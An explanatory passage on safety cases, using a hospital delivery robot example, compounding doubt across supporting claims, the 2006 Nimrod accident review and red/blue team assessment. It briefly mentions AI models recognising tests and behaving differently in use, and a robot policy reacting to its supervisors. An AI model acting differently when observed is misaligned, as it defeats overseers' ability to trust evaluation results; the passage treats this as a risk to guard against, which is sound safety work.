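A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a top claim, such as that a hospital's delivery robots will seriously injure at most one person per million hours on two named wards. The developer divides this into supporting claims and gives evidence for each. Some of the evidence is numerical, and the rest shows why the numbers apply to those wards.

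| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers the main dangers | Two separate hazard analyses and a near-miss log | Both teams overlook the same hazard |
| The robot stops for people | Staged encounters and a fault tree | One cause blinds both sensors |
| The robot behaves on the ward as in tests | Supervised trials during ordinary shifts | The policy reacts to the supervisors |
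| Patients come near the robot as often as assumed | Two weeks of observation | Visiting patterns change |

The top claim can be much less certain than any of the claims that support it. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four supporting claims, and the case needs all of them, the 5% doubts could add up to 20%, leaving 80% confidence in the top claim, however precise the numbers in any one row are.

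The objections to numbers also apply to safety cases. A safety case can omit a hazard or rest on a flawed model, assessors may disagree about it, and a developer who wants approval has a reason to look for supporting evidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

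A safety case has the advantage that critics can see which assumption to attack. Li and colleagues argue that a case that relies on a test models easily recognise must allow for the models behaving differently in use. They recommend publishing detectability scores alongside the safety results. To counter bias, Ord and colleagues suggest a "blue" team that assesses the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to show that the danger is real. Each team would criticise the other's work.

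The developer can also state in advance what would count against the case. If the case treats the delivery robot's two sensors as independent, both should almost never miss the same patient. If they do so even once in the first few months, that would be a strong reason to take the robot off the ward and revise the model, even if nobody was hurt.
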